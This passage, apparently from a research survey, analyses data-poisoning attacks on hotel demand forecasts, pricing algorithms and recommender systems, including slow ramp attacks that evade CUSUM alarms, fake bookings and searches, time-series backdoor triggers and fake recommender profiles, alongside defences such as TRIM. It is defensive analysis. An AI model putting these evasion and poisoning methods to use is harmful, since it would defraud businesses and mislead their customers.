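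Slow attacks work better on some detectors than on others. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and retrain as new data arrives, and found them more robust to poisoning than models in other fields. This may be because physical laws govern a plant's sensor readings and limit which false readings look plausible together. Hotel bookings have no such constraint, because demand can rise by 30% for many ordinary reasons.

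### Genuine demand drifts too

Bookings could also grow by 0.3 rooms a day without an attacker, because summer is coming or a new air route is bringing new customers. The daily totals would then follow the same path as in the attack, and so would the forecast, the residuals and the CUSUM. No test that uses only these totals can tell the two cases apart. A promotion that becomes popular over several weeks can look the same.

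An operator who blocks new data whenever it triggers an alarm will miss real growth, but investigating every alarm means spending much of the year on ordinary seasonal changes. After a few harmless alarms, staff may raise the threshold, which lets a later attacker shift the data further without being noticed.

A seasonal model removes some of these false alarms because it forecasts the spring rise in demand. But it learns seasonal patterns from past years, so if an attacker inflates bookings one spring, the next spring's forecast may include some of that increase. The attacker can also start during a genuine rise, when the operator expects demand to exceed the forecast and has an innocent explanation for the excess.

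The same ambiguity affects drift detectors. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that these detectors are normally designed on the assumption that every change in the data comes from a real change in its source. An attacker can therefore use false data to imitate drift and make the model adapt to it. Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector trained to resist such data, which can help when false records look different from genuine ones but can't separate two identical streams of bookings.

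Another approach is to use a baseline that doesn't move. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies filters for a classifier that updates after every example. It shows that limiting the size of each example, much as the alarm at 15 rooms limits how surprising each day can be, is usually a weak defence. An attacker who can add examples anywhere in the stream needs only a fixed number of extra examples to bring the final model ten times closer to his target. Filters that measure distance from typical examples can do better, and under some conditions they make the target unreachable. But the operator has to build these filters from clean starting data that the attacker can't alter.

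A booking site may not know which of its data is clean, and even clean reference data goes out of date. A filter built on last winter's bookings would reject many of this summer's genuine guests. The operator therefore has to update the reference data sometimes, and each update gives the attacker another chance to influence it. Updating it less often than the model, and only with bookings that ended in a paid stay, would make the attack slower and more expensive.

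Data from outside the booking series is more useful for telling the two kinds of drift apart. A new air route brings guests who check in, pay and eat breakfast, and it probably raises bookings at other hotels in the town too. Fake bookings produce none of this unless the attacker pays for it. The operator can compare the rise in bookings with arrivals and demand at similar hotels, though this evidence comes late when guests book months ahead.

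### What patience costs the attacker

The table compares three ways of making the forecast in the hotel example 27 rooms too high.

| Fake demand | Days needed | Fake room-nights by then | Highest average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rooms a day from the start | 22 | 660 | 30 |
| Growing by 0.3 rooms a day | 99 | about 1,500 | 3 |
| Growing by 0.15 rooms a day | 189 | about 2,700 | 1.5 |

The attacker needs more than twice as many fake room-nights to avoid the simple alarm, and roughly four times as many to stay within the CUSUM's allowance. He then has to book 30 rooms a day to keep the forecast where it is. If he stops, about half of the false rise disappears within a week.

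On a busy site, the attacker also has to match the scale of genuine activity. Kloft and Laskov think supplying 5% to 20% of the traffic on a highly visible website would probably cost more than most attackers could justify.

The time a slow attack takes is also a disadvantage for the attacker. Someone who wants to distort prices for a festival weekend has to start months earlier and hope that the site doesn't change its model or its cancellation rules in the meantime. Every extra week also gives the operator more evidence for the account-level checks covered later. The operator would lose much of this advantage by deleting booking records after 30 days. By day 100 of the ramp in the example, the site would have deleted the records of about half of the fake bookings, along with all records from before the attack began.

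## Can fake bookings and searches distort a demand forecast?

A forecast that is too high loses a hotel money only once someone acts on it. Hotels and airlines use forecasts to set prices and to decide how many rooms or seats to hold back from early discount bookings so they can sell them later at full price. The system records a false booking as demand, the forecasting model adds it to the expected total, and the pricing system then charges more or holds back more rooms. Genuine guests' responses then enter the training data.

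### What a 10% overforecast costs

Suppose a hotel with 200 rooms charges €100 to guests who book early and €200 to those who book late, and it could fill every room at the early price. It expects 80 late guests, so it sells 120 rooms early and holds back 80. If its forecast is 10% too high, it holds back 88 rooms and sells only 112 early. Only 80 late guests arrive, so eight rooms stay empty. The hotel loses 8 × €100 = €800, about 3% of the €28,000 it would have earned that night.

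This calculation assumes that exactly 80 late guests always come, but in practice the number varies, and on a busy night some of the eight extra rooms sell for €200. A standard formula called Littlewood's rule accounts for this by holding back another room as long as its chance of selling late, multiplied by the late price, exceeds the early price. If late demand has a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, the rule still holds back 80 rooms. Holding back 88, a 10% overforecast, then costs about €166 a night on average, and a 20% overforecast costs about €620. Small errors therefore cost fairly little, but doubling the error almost quadruples the loss.

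### Bookings that never become guests

Some forecasting models, unlike the simple pickup method, allow for cancellations, but false bookings can still mislead them. If 20% of bookings are usually cancelled, the model expects eight guests from ten new bookings, so ten false bookings raise the forecast by eight guests who will never arrive.

Once the attacker cancels the fake bookings, the error changes direction and the forecast of arrivals becomes too low. Suppose guests made 100 genuine bookings last season and cancelled 20 of them, while an attacker made ten and cancelled them all. The recorded cancellation rate is 30 out of 110, or 27%. A hotel that uses this rate will accept 275 bookings to fill 200 rooms, when 250 would be enough. If genuine guests still cancel 20% of the time, 220 people will arrive and the hotel must turn 20 away. Deleting every cancelled booking from the data wouldn't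 solve this, because the model learns the rate from genuine cancellations.

An attacker may not need to complete a booking, because some sites take a room or seat off sale for a few minutes while the customer enters payment details. If each hold lasts 20 minutes, keeping the last ten seats on a flight off sale for a day takes 720 holds. Genuine customers see a full flight and leave, so the records show false interest and lack some real sales. A forecast based on completed sales will be too low, while one that treats a full flight as a sign of unmet demand may be too high. The operator should easily notice 720 unpaid holds, unless it records only completed sales.

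Fake searches cost less than fake bookings, and they can first raise a forecast and then lower it. Suppose a model has learned that 10,000 searches for a date lead to 200 bookings. If bots add 5,000 searches, the forecast rises to 300 without any retraining. If the bots continue until the model retrains, the new training data contain 15,000 searches for the same 200 bookings, so the model learns to predict fewer bookings per search. The forecast returns to 200. When the bots stop, the 10,000 genuine searches produce a forecast of only 133. An attacker could therefore lower a forecast by adding fake searches until the model retrains and then stopping. A bot that only collects prices for a comparison site would have the same effect by accident.

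### Adding false records to a regression

The search model in this example is a simple regression, which predicts a number from other numbers. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training minimises squared errors, as in matrix factorisation, so records far from the fitted line strongly influence the fit. A record ten units from the line adds as much to the total squared error as 100 records one unit from it.

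The attacker adds records to the training data and can give each one any inputs and any outcome within the normal range. He starts with copies of genuine records and flips their outcomes towards the opposite end of the range, so that a cheap house is listed as expensive. A gradient method then adjusts both the inputs and the outcomes to do more damage, whereas earlier attacks on classifiers kept the label of each fake record fixed. A faster attack needs much less knowledge of the model. It draws records from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the genuine data, then moves their values to the edges of the range.

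Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on samples of 1,400 records about drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with fake records making up 4% to 20% of the training data. In the worst case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. At 20% poisoning, the predicted dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. At 8% poisoning, it changed by at least 75% for half of them. The attacks did less damage on the loan data, perhaps because a straight line already fitted those records badly.

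This attacker doesn't edit any existing records, so what he can do is fairly close to what a customer can do. How close depends on what the site treats as a record. If a model learns from one row per booking, for example to predict cancellations, each false booking adds a row, and the attacker decides whether to cancel. If it learns from one row per night, his bookings change only part of a row that the site would have recorded anyway, and he can't choose that night's weather or the number of genuine guests. The experiments aimed to make predictions worse in general, and Jagielski and colleagues left attacks on particular predictions to future work.

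Their defence, called TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the records with the smallest errors. If the data contains $n$ genuine records and some fakes, TRIM looks for the parameters $\theta$ and the set $I$ of $n$ records that together give the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \mathcal{L}(D_I,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |I|=n.$$

It starts with a random set of $n$ records, fits the model to them, and calculates the error of every record in the data. It then keeps the $n$ records with the smallest errors, refits the model, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

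Suppose a model predicts demand as the average of its records, which include five genuine nights of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 rooms and a false record of 160. If TRIM's random starting set of five records leaves out 98 and includes 160, the average is 112.4. The false record is furthest from this average, so TRIM drops it and brings back 98. The average is then 100, and the set no longer changes.

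In the tests on two common kinds of regression, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's. An older method called Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, did much worse, and in one test its error was more than three times the undefended model's. Jagielski and colleagues explain that the older methods are designed to handle outliers, while the fake records in their tests resemble the genuine data.

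They also prove a limit on the damage that any kind of fake record can do. With one fake for every five genuine records, the best solution to TRIM's problem has an average error of at most 1.25 times the clean model's training loss on a subset containing 80% of the genuine records. The proof doesn't limit the error on the other 20%, and it doesn't cover cases where TRIM stops at a solution that isn't the best one, which can happen.

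For a hotel, the biggest problem is that genuine demand has outliers too. If the night with 160 rooms fell during a real festival, TRIM would still drop it, and the forecast for next year's festival would be too low. The operator also has to estimate how many records are fake. TRIM discards genuine nights if the estimate is too high and keeps some fakes if it is too low. It also can't help when every night's total includes a few false bookings, because there are no clean records to keep.

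### Energy and phone traffic

Experiments on actual forecasts mostly give the attacker more access than a customer has. Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, predicted the electricity use of appliances in a low-energy house from room sensors and weather data. Their attacker alters sensor readings on the way to the server, then uses Jagielski and colleagues' method to poison the training data. The main result is that poisoning 10% of the data changed a prediction by up to 287%. The table shows some of these changes for three kinds of regression, with a column for each share of data poisoned. Ridge and lasso, unlike ordinary regression, penalise large weights.

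| Kind of regression | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.07% | 91.10% | 95.17% | 139.25% | 186.28% | 281.46% |
| Ridge | 23.25% | 53.11% | 105.28% | 128.53% | 158.39% | 263.67% |
| Lasso | 27.46% | 51.62% | 118.17% | 145.64% | 169.79% | 287.96% |

All of these figures describe one prediction, for a moment when the appliances used 580 watt-hours. The larger figures also look as if someone calculated them from the smaller ones. For each kind of regression, the figure for each poisoning level from 5% to 10% equals the 4% figure plus the figure for the level four points lower, to within 0.01 points. The 10% figure, for example, equals the 6% figure plus the 4% figure. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the 287% is weak evidence of what 10% poisoning does.

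In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile phone base stations in Milan. Their neural network predicted each hour's volume from the volumes one, two and 24 hours before. They trained it on seven weeks of data and tested it on the eighth. The attacker knew the whole model and could change any recorded volume by up to 30% of the range in the training data.

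Without an attack, the mean squared error was 0.0173. It rose to 0.0212 when the attacker changed one of the three inputs in a fifth of the sequences, and to 0.1145 when he changed every input in every sequence. These tests changed the inputs to a model already trained on clean data, so this is an adversarial attack as defined earlier, although Ilbert and colleagues call it data poisoning. The results therefore don't show how training on the altered records would affect the forecasts.

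The attacker edits stored records in this experiment too. A customer could raise the recorded volume by making extra calls but couldn't lower it, and would have to make extra calls at all 100 stations to match the strongest attack. Ilbert and colleagues propose a defence that includes a classifier to detect altered data. It wrongly flagged about 39% of the clean sequences, probably because call volumes naturally vary so much. A program then corrected the flagged sequences before forecasting, and the error on clean data rose only to about 0.019.

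### Forecasts with a hidden trigger

In a backdoor attack, a model works normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to models that forecast many related series at once, such as readings from a network of road sensors.

The attacker first finds the moments when a clean model forecasts worst, because these turned out to be the easiest to attack. At each one, he overwrites four time steps with the trigger and the next seven with the pattern he wants the model to forecast. In training, the model learns that the pattern follows the trigger. Later, the attacker writes the trigger into live data to get the false forecast.

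In the main experiments, the attack targeted 3% of the time steps and 30% of the series in data on road traffic, weather and electricity equipment. The models used 12 past steps to forecast the next 12. The average gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern was 44% to 84% smaller than with a clean model. On one traffic dataset it fell from 35.6 to 17.5, while the error on ordinary inputs rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. Much of the reduction didn't depend on careful design, since randomly generated triggers lowered the gap to 22.0.

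Lin and colleagues also tried two anomaly-detection programs, which scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

A hotel guest could not easily copy this attack. BackTime designs its triggers so that their rises and falls roughly cancel out, but a guest can add bookings and can't overwrite other people's. He could imitate a fall by cancelling false bookings he had made earlier, but genuine demand would still change the trigger's shape. Lin and colleagues don't test triggers distorted in this way.

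Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, extend the forecast horizon from 12 steps to 720, equivalent to a month of hourly forecasts. The effect of a short trigger normally fades long before that, so BadTime spreads the trigger over several related series and places each piece at the delay with the strongest statistical link to the target. In a hotel forecast, this could mean altering searches some weeks before the bookings they usually predict.

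Xiang and colleagues report that BadTime works when 1% of the training samples are poisoned and changes the error on clean data by less than 1% on average. Only one of the defences they tested, further training on half of the original data, removed almost all of the backdoor.

The attacker in BadTime is even less like a customer. He runs the company that trains the model, so he can change the training procedure as well as the data, and he later tampers with a few of the model's live inputs. A hotel that buys forecasts from an outside firm could face this threat from the firm or from someone who has broken into the firm's systems, but not from a guest.

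### Prices that learn from fake customers

Some sellers skip a separate demand forecast and use an algorithm that tries different prices and learns from the bookings. Fake customers can mislead this algorithm directly.

Suppose half of genuine visitors book at €100, nobody books at €200, and the share falls in a straight line between them. At price $p$, the hotel earns $p(1-p/200)$ per genuine visitor. The best price is €100, which earns €50. Fake visitors book at every price and cancel later. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all visitors and the algorithm counts their bookings as sales, it chooses a price of $100/(1-\varepsilon)$. The share of genuine revenue that the hotel loses is

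$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

| Share of visitors who are fake | Price chosen | Genuine revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €105 | 0.3% |
| 10% | €111 | 1.2% |
| 20% | €125 | 6.3% |
| 30% | €143 | 18.4% |

As with the overforecast, the loss starts small and then grows quickly. These fake visitors are not very efficient, because they book at good prices as well as bad ones. Suppose instead that the algorithm compares only €100 and €150, and the fake visitors book only at €150. It then chooses €150 once fakes exceed about 7.7% of visitors, and the hotel loses 25% of its genuine revenue. In the earlier case, the same share of fakes would have cost it only 0.7%. If the algorithm then stops trying €100, the error may persist even after the fake visitors leave.

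*Robust Dynamic Assortment Optimization in the Presence of Outlier Customers* (2019) studies a similar problem for a retailer that is learning which products to display. In its simulation, some products would be very profitable if they sold, but typical customers don't want them. A learning algorithm would normally soon stop offering them. The simulation adds outlier customers who do want these products and who arrive in blocks, as shoppers might during a holiday. Their purchases make the products look both popular and profitable. The paper reports that its robust algorithm performs better under these conditions than two standard learning methods.

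Outliers that arrive in blocks can distort a learning algorithm's first choices, which it makes with little data. If 50 of a hotel's first 100 visitors are outliers, they supply half the evidence for those choices, even if they are only 0.5% of the year's 10,000 visitors. Honest customers can be outliers too. A wedding party that pays €150 a room brings in real money, but it is a poor guide to what next week's guests will pay.

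### Fake reservations on a real booking site

These papers describe experiments and simulations, and none documents a real attacker who set out to poison a forecast in travel, retail or ride-hailing. Fake reservations are common, however. According to IT Brew's *How Booking.com is combating fraud on its platform*, Booking.com blocked about 1.5 million phishing-related fake reservations in 2023 and 250,000 in 2024. These were meant to trick people into giving away passwords or payment details, not to manipulate forecasts.

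The figures show that people can attempt fake reservations on a very large scale, but not how many got past the site's checks. IT Brew attributes the 2024 decrease to new controls. Better controls could reduce the number of blocked reservations by discouraging attempts, but the number would also fall if more fakes went undetected. Any fake reservations that got through would have counted as demand, whatever their purpose. A fraud team that closes an account for making fake reservations should therefore also remove its bookings from the forecasting data.

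## How much fake data does it take to bias a recommender?

Published experiments have used between one and several hundred fake accounts to promote a target item. Most papers report the number of fake accounts as a percentage of genuine users, called the injection ratio, but the same ratio has produced very different results. At a ratio of 1%, the target appeared in 0.4% of users' top-ten lists in one experiment and 42% in another.

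Most of the figures below come from four papers. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) attacked recommenders built on a graph of users and items, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) attacked ones built on neural networks. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) needed only one fake profile, and *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used between one and 15.

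| Source | Dataset | Genuine users | Fake accounts | Ratio | Recommender | Attacker knows | Target's exposure, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Last.fm music | 701 | 35 | 5% | Neural network | Data and model | HR@10: 0.03% → 1.61% |
| Huang and colleagues | MovieLens-1M films | 6,040 | 302 | 5% | Neural network | Data and model | HR@10: 0% → 0.60% |
| Zhao and colleagues (PUDA) | Amazon beauty products | 40,226 | about 800 | 2% | Language model | 20% of the data | HR@10: 0.01% → 0.04% |
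| Fang and colleagues | MovieLens-100K films | 943 | 9 | 1% | Graph | Data and model | HR@10: 0% → 0.42% |
| Fang and colleagues | Amazon video | 5,073 | 51 | 1% | Graph | Data and model | HR@10: 0.01% → 5.76% |
| Fang and colleagues | Amazon video | 5,073 | 51 | 1% | Matrix factorisation | Data | HR@10: 0.01% → 41.58% |
| Yang and colleagues (RAGAN) | Amazon musical instruments | 1,429 | 7 | 0.5% | DeepCoNN | Data | HR@10: 0% → 33% |
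| Mao and colleagues | Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0.1% | Matrix factorisation | Half the data | HR@20: 0% → 1.14% |
| Huang and Li | Tools and home improvement | 1,208 | 1 | 0.08% | Neural network (VAE) | Data | HR@50: not reported → 63.6% |
| Huang and Li | Tools and home improvement | 1,208 | 1 | 0.08% | Matrix factorisation | Data | HR@50: not reported → 0.7% |
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon Books | 21,965 | 5 | 0.05% | Matrix factorisation | Half the data | HR@20: 0% → 0.38% |
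| Mao and colleagues | MovieLens-1M films | 6,040 | 1 | 0.05% | Matrix factorisation | Half the data | HR@20: 5.8% → 6.2% |

### What "580 times" means

The best-known figure comes from Fang and colleagues, who report that fake accounts equal to 1% of users made an unpopular video reach about 580 times as many people. On average, a target video appeared on about 0.5 of 5,073 users' lists before the attack and about 292 afterwards. The effect is real, but the multiple is sensitive to rounding because it divides by a number close to zero. The paper rounds the starting hit ratio to 0.0001, which is consistent with a multiple anywhere from under 400 to over 1,100.

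For targets picked at random from the whole catalogue, the hit ratio rose 33-fold, from 0.19% to 6.25%. In percentage points, these targets gained slightly more than the unpopular ones.

More than half of the gain also needed no clever design. Profiles with random fillers took the unpopular videos from 0.01% to 3.17%, more than 300 times their starting exposure. The video data was simply easy to attack, and the way this recommender works shows why. It simulates a walk that starts at a user, moves to an item the user has rated, then to someone else who has rated that item, and so on. The long-run share of time spent at each point satisfies

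$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u+\alpha\,e_u,$$

where $Q$ holds the probabilities of each move, which are proportional to the ratings, and $e_u$ marks the starting user. At every step the walk jumps back to the start with probability $\alpha$, which was 0.3 in the main experiments. The recommender shows the user the unrated items with the largest shares.

A fake account gives the walk a route from its filler items to the target. The average item in the video data has only 4.5 ratings, so if all ratings are equal, adding a fake one sends about 18% of the walks leaving that item to the fake account. The average film in MovieLens-100K has 59 ratings, so the share is under 2%. The number of ratings the target receives also matters. In the video data, 51 fake accounts give a target with at most five genuine ratings more than eleven times the average number of ratings per video. On MovieLens-100K, the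 same 1% ratio gives the target nine fake ratings, and the attack reached about four people.

The contrast between the video and film data was even greater when Fang and colleagues used the same profiles on matrix factorisation, a model the attacker hadn't planned for. The share of users the targets reached rose from 0.01% to 42% in the video data, but only from 1.04% to 1.24% in the film data. Random profiles did just as well on both. In the video data, roughly doubling the number of fake accounts from 25 to 51 increased the share of users reached about twelvefold, from 3.4% to 42%.

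*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) also found that the share of filled cells in the ratings table affects how well attacks work, but the attacks it tested changed the model's parameters directly instead of adding fake users.

### More fake accounts than people reached

Huang and colleagues attacked NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. Their attack trains its own copy of the model, adjusts it to favour the target item, and uses its predictions to choose each fake account's filler items. They trained the recommender 30 times and averaged the results, because neural recommenders can differ noticeably between training runs.

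Adding 35 fake accounts to a music recommender with 701 genuine users, a ratio of 5%, increased the number of listeners an unpopular artist reached from 0.2 to 11 on average, or about 53 times. On MovieLens-1M, 302 fake accounts put an unpopular film on the recommendation lists of 36 genuine users. The attack beat older ones in these tests, but the attacker still had to run several fake accounts for every person reached.

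A hotel owner might create that many fake accounts if each took a few clicks, but probably not if each required a paid stay. The hit ratio counts recommendation lists at one moment, so the figures could understate what a hotel earns by staying on those lists for months.

### One fake account

Huang and Li asked how much a single fake account could bias a recommender. Their method, SUI-Attack, searches for a profile that influences the model as much as possible. It chooses up to 50 items from a pool of items that share genuine users with the target, plus some popular items added to make the profile look less odd.

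After the attack, the target appeared in the top 50 for between 0.7% and 63.6% of users, depending on the dataset and the recommender. But the paper gives no figures for the same recommenders without an attack, so the gain is unknown. On the tools data, the model that reached 63.6% was at zero after an attack with one bandwagon profile, so the targets probably started near zero there. With NCF, another neural recommender, even the weakest single-profile attack ended at 16.3%, and much of that exposure may have existed already.

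The 63.6% may also be partly due to chance. On the same model, one profile with random fillers reached 20.3% and one bandwagon profile reached 0%, and such a large difference between two crude profiles suggests the model may be unstable. The experiment used only five target items per dataset, so if the hit ratio is an average over them, a single item that appears on every user's list adds 20 percentage points. Repeated training runs with and without the fake account would show how much the result varies by chance.

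Counting accounts also understates the amount of fake data. In the car products data, the average genuine user has seven interactions, while the fake account can have 50. With 50, it makes up 0.03% of the accounts but 0.24% of the interactions.

### IndirectAD: promoting one item through another

Mao and colleagues tried to lower the ratio. They argue that earlier attacks generally needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of users, which is a lot of accounts on a large site. Their attack promotes the target item through a second one, which they call the trigger item. Suppose it is hard to get the recommender to show the Mill to a group of guests but easy to get it to show them the Harbour. The attacker promotes the Harbour to them and puts both hotels in the same fake profiles, so the recommender learns to treat the two as related and starts showing the Mill as well.

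The attacker trains a surrogate on half of the data. To choose the trigger, he tries each candidate item $i$ for one round of optimisation and measures how much the attack loss falls:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(i)=\mathcal{L}(\theta,D)-\mathcal{L}(\text{Update}(\theta,i),D).$$

The item with the largest fall is the easiest to promote. The attacker then fills the fake profiles at random, adds the trigger and the target to each one, and improves the profiles by gradient steps on a combined loss,

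$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}.$$

Mao and colleagues set $\alpha$ (unrelated to the restart probability above) to 0.5, and other values made little difference. The choice of trigger mattered more. The hit ratio on Amazon Books was 0.53% when they picked the item that already ranked best with the target group relative to everyone else, and 1.14% when they picked the item that was easiest to promote.

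IndirectAD's main result is a hit ratio of 1.14% at a poisoning ratio of 0.1%. At a poisoning ratio of 0.05%, its hit ratio was 0.38%. Tang and colleagues' attack, the closest comparison, scored zero at both poisoning ratios. These figures are for a group of similar readers, not all users. For a group chosen at random, IndirectAD's hit ratio was 0.40% at the higher poisoning ratio and 0.01% at the lower one, where it reached less than one person on average.

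Even in the favourable group, the fake accounts affected very few readers. The published percentages match 12 and 4 divided by 1,050, which is about the size of one of the paper's ten reader clusters in half of the dataset. If those are the underlying counts, ten fake accounts put the target on twelve lists and five put it on four. In a related test on random readers, the target's average position was still around 20,300th out of 20,679 books, so almost nothing had changed for most readers.

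IndirectAD's advantage over Tang and colleagues' attack is also less clear than it looks from the zeros. In another set of runs on Amazon Books with randomly chosen readers, Tang and colleagues' attack reached 0.31% at the 0.1% ratio, and IndirectAD reached 0.74%. At the 0.05% ratio, they reached 0.15% and 0.19%, a gap within the spread between runs. IndirectAD is probably the stronger attack at 0.1%, but the evidence at 0.05% is mixed.

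The lowest ratio, 0.05%, hardly makes sense on MovieLens-1M. It would mean three fake accounts for the full 6,040 users, but Mao and colleagues calculate the ratio on half of the users, so they used one. That account raised the hit ratio on one of the neural recommenders from 7.04% to 7.25%. But the two unattacked versions of that recommender, reported next to the two ratios, scored 6.41% and 7.04%, a difference three times as large as the supposed effect of the attack.

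Mao and colleagues describe the low ratio as a risk under their assumptions, not as proof that the attack would work on a commercial site. An attacker would still have to pay for accounts, keep their activity plausible over time, and get past a platform's bot detection. The researchers ran some offline detectors on the profiles but tested none of these steps.

### Why else the figures differ

Results vary partly because papers measure exposure using recommendation lists of different lengths. In Fang and colleagues' test on video data, with 3% fake accounts, the target was the top recommendation for 6.7% of users and in the top 20 for 23%. VENOMREC's 72%, mentioned earlier, is also for top-20 lists, and that attack altered the product itself as well as users' histories.

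The popularity of the target has no consistent effect. With 5% fake accounts, Huang and colleagues' attack boosted unpopular films more than random ones on MovieLens-100K, but less on MovieLens-1M. On Amazon Books, at the 0.1% ratio, Mao and colleagues raised the share of readers from 0.67% to 0.97% for the most popular titles and from zero to 0.15% for the least popular half. The popular titles gained twice as many readers, but the least popular gained more relative to where they started. The main IndirectAD experiments promoted items that were already more popular than three quarters of the catalogue, so they provide little evidence about promoting a hotel with no guests.

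Longer fake profiles don't always make an attack more effective. Fang and colleagues found that adding fillers weakened their attack on the film data but strengthened it on the video data. Huang and colleagues got their best result on MovieLens-100K with 20 fillers, and suggest that in longer profiles some fillers compete with the target.

Having more of the data helped Huang and colleagues' attack only slightly. With 30% of the MovieLens-1M ratings, it reached 0.92% of users for random targets, compared with 0.99% when it had all of them. The bandwagon attack's reach fell further with less data, from 0.80% to 0.60%. An attacker who only had data from another site would probably do worse, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge.

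All the experiments in the table also end after one training run. In the feedback loop simulated by Li, Shao and Lyu, bandwagon profiles had almost no effect at ratios up to 15% and a clear effect only at 25%.

Which users are most vulnerable to fake profiles varies by dataset. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) found that less active users were less affected on Yelp, while the most active users were less affected on MovieLens.

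### From percentages to accounts

A ratio turns into an account number by simple multiplication.

| Ratio | Site with 10,000 users | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 5% | 500 | 50,000 | 5 million |

The largest dataset in the table of experiments has about 40,000 users, and there is no obvious reason why the number of fake users required should grow in proportion to the number of genuine ones. If it does, a large site is fairly safe from a hotel owner and his friends, though perhaps not from a business that sells fake accounts.

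There is one theoretical argument for thinking in ratios. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied what they call linear algorithms. These predict from a weighted mixture of what they would learn from honest data alone and from fake data alone. As a user rates more products, it becomes clearer which of the two describes that user, and the fake part loses weight. If a fraction $r$ of the data is fake and the user has already rated $n$ products, then

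$$\text{distortion}\le\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of users, so the guarantee is the same for small and huge sites. In the paper's example, a system that predicts 80% of likes and dislikes correctly can stay above 75% with 10% fake data if it waits until each user has rated 21 products.

However, this bound doesn't protect the Mill's competitors, because it limits only the average distortion over all the products a user rates. Yan and Van Roy say it guarantees nothing for any single product. An attacker who promotes one hotel out of 10,000 barely changes the average. The bound also doesn't hold for recommenders that compare users with their nearest neighbours.

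When an attack targets a single item, the amount of genuine data about that item probably matters more than the size of the site. The average title in the Amazon Books data has about eight interactions, and ten fake accounts add ten more. If the site grows a hundredfold but its catalogue stays the same size, the average book has about 800 interactions, and an attacker needs around 1,000 accounts to keep the same balance, as the ratio implies. If the catalogue grows a hundredfold too, the average book still has about eight interactions, and ten accounts would still outnumber them. In that case, the ratio would overstate the number of accounts needed by a factor of up to 100.

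Other effects make the attack harder. A larger catalogue has more items competing for the same 20 places. Ten accounts can also resemble only a limited number of readers. They might still reach twelve readers on the larger site, but out of two million that is a hit ratio close to zero.

The Mill competes with hotels in its own town for guests who want to stay there, so the share of fake accounts may be better measured against those guests than against all of a booking site's users. If a site has 100 million users and 20,000 of them look for a room in that town, 0.1% of the relevant guests is 20 accounts, while 0.1% of all users is 100,000. A recommender trained on the whole site also learns from everyone else, so 20 fake accounts may be too few, but the number needed could be much closer to 20 than to 100,000.

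In the table's offline tests, which had between about 700 and 40,000 users, fake accounts equal to 0.1% to 5% of the genuine ones raised a target item's exposure. The increase was usually less than two percentage points, but on sparse data the item occasionally reached a third of users or more. The results at 0.05% are too close to the noise to establish a lower limit, and none of the figures is a threshold for a commercial site.

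An experiment that varies only the size of the site is needed to settle how the number of fake profiles required depends on scale. A platform with tens of millions of users could draw samples of 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million users from its own logs, and choose targets with the same number of genuine interactions in each. It could then measure how many fake profiles it takes to reach 1% of users and how many it takes to reach 1,000 users. It would have to train each recommender many times with and without the fake profiles, and repeat the experiment with a fixed catalogue and a growing one. If the number of fake profiles needed rises in proportion to the number of users, the ratios in the literature are a fair guide to large sites. If it stays nearly flat, a few dozen accounts could be enough on a site of any size.

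## What has been shown on real platforms?

The attacks described so far mostly targeted recommenders that the researchers themselves had trained on public datasets. A few studies have tested attacks on live websites, and some companies have published data about attacks on their own systems. In the most direct test, reported in 2017, Yang and Gong tried their co-visitation attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

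### Three weeks on five live websites

On each site, Yang and Gong picked 40 target items at random. They tried to get 20 of these onto as many "people also viewed" lists as possible and to push the other 20 off such lists. The anchors, which are the items whose lists they wanted to change, came from the same category as the target or had similar keywords. They attacked only lists based on views, because faking purchases would have meant paying for the items.

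The whole experiment ran on one eight-core server. Collecting recommendation lists and estimating figures that the sites didn't publish took about a week, and the fake visits took another three weeks. Every 12 hours the server checked which lists had changed, and it replaced some of the anchors whose lists hadn't changed after two or more rounds.

On YouTube, the server made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, and the recommendation lists took 24 to 48 hours to change. The attack succeeded on more than half of the anchor videos. By the end, each promoted video was among the first nine recommendations beside an average of more than 200 other videos.

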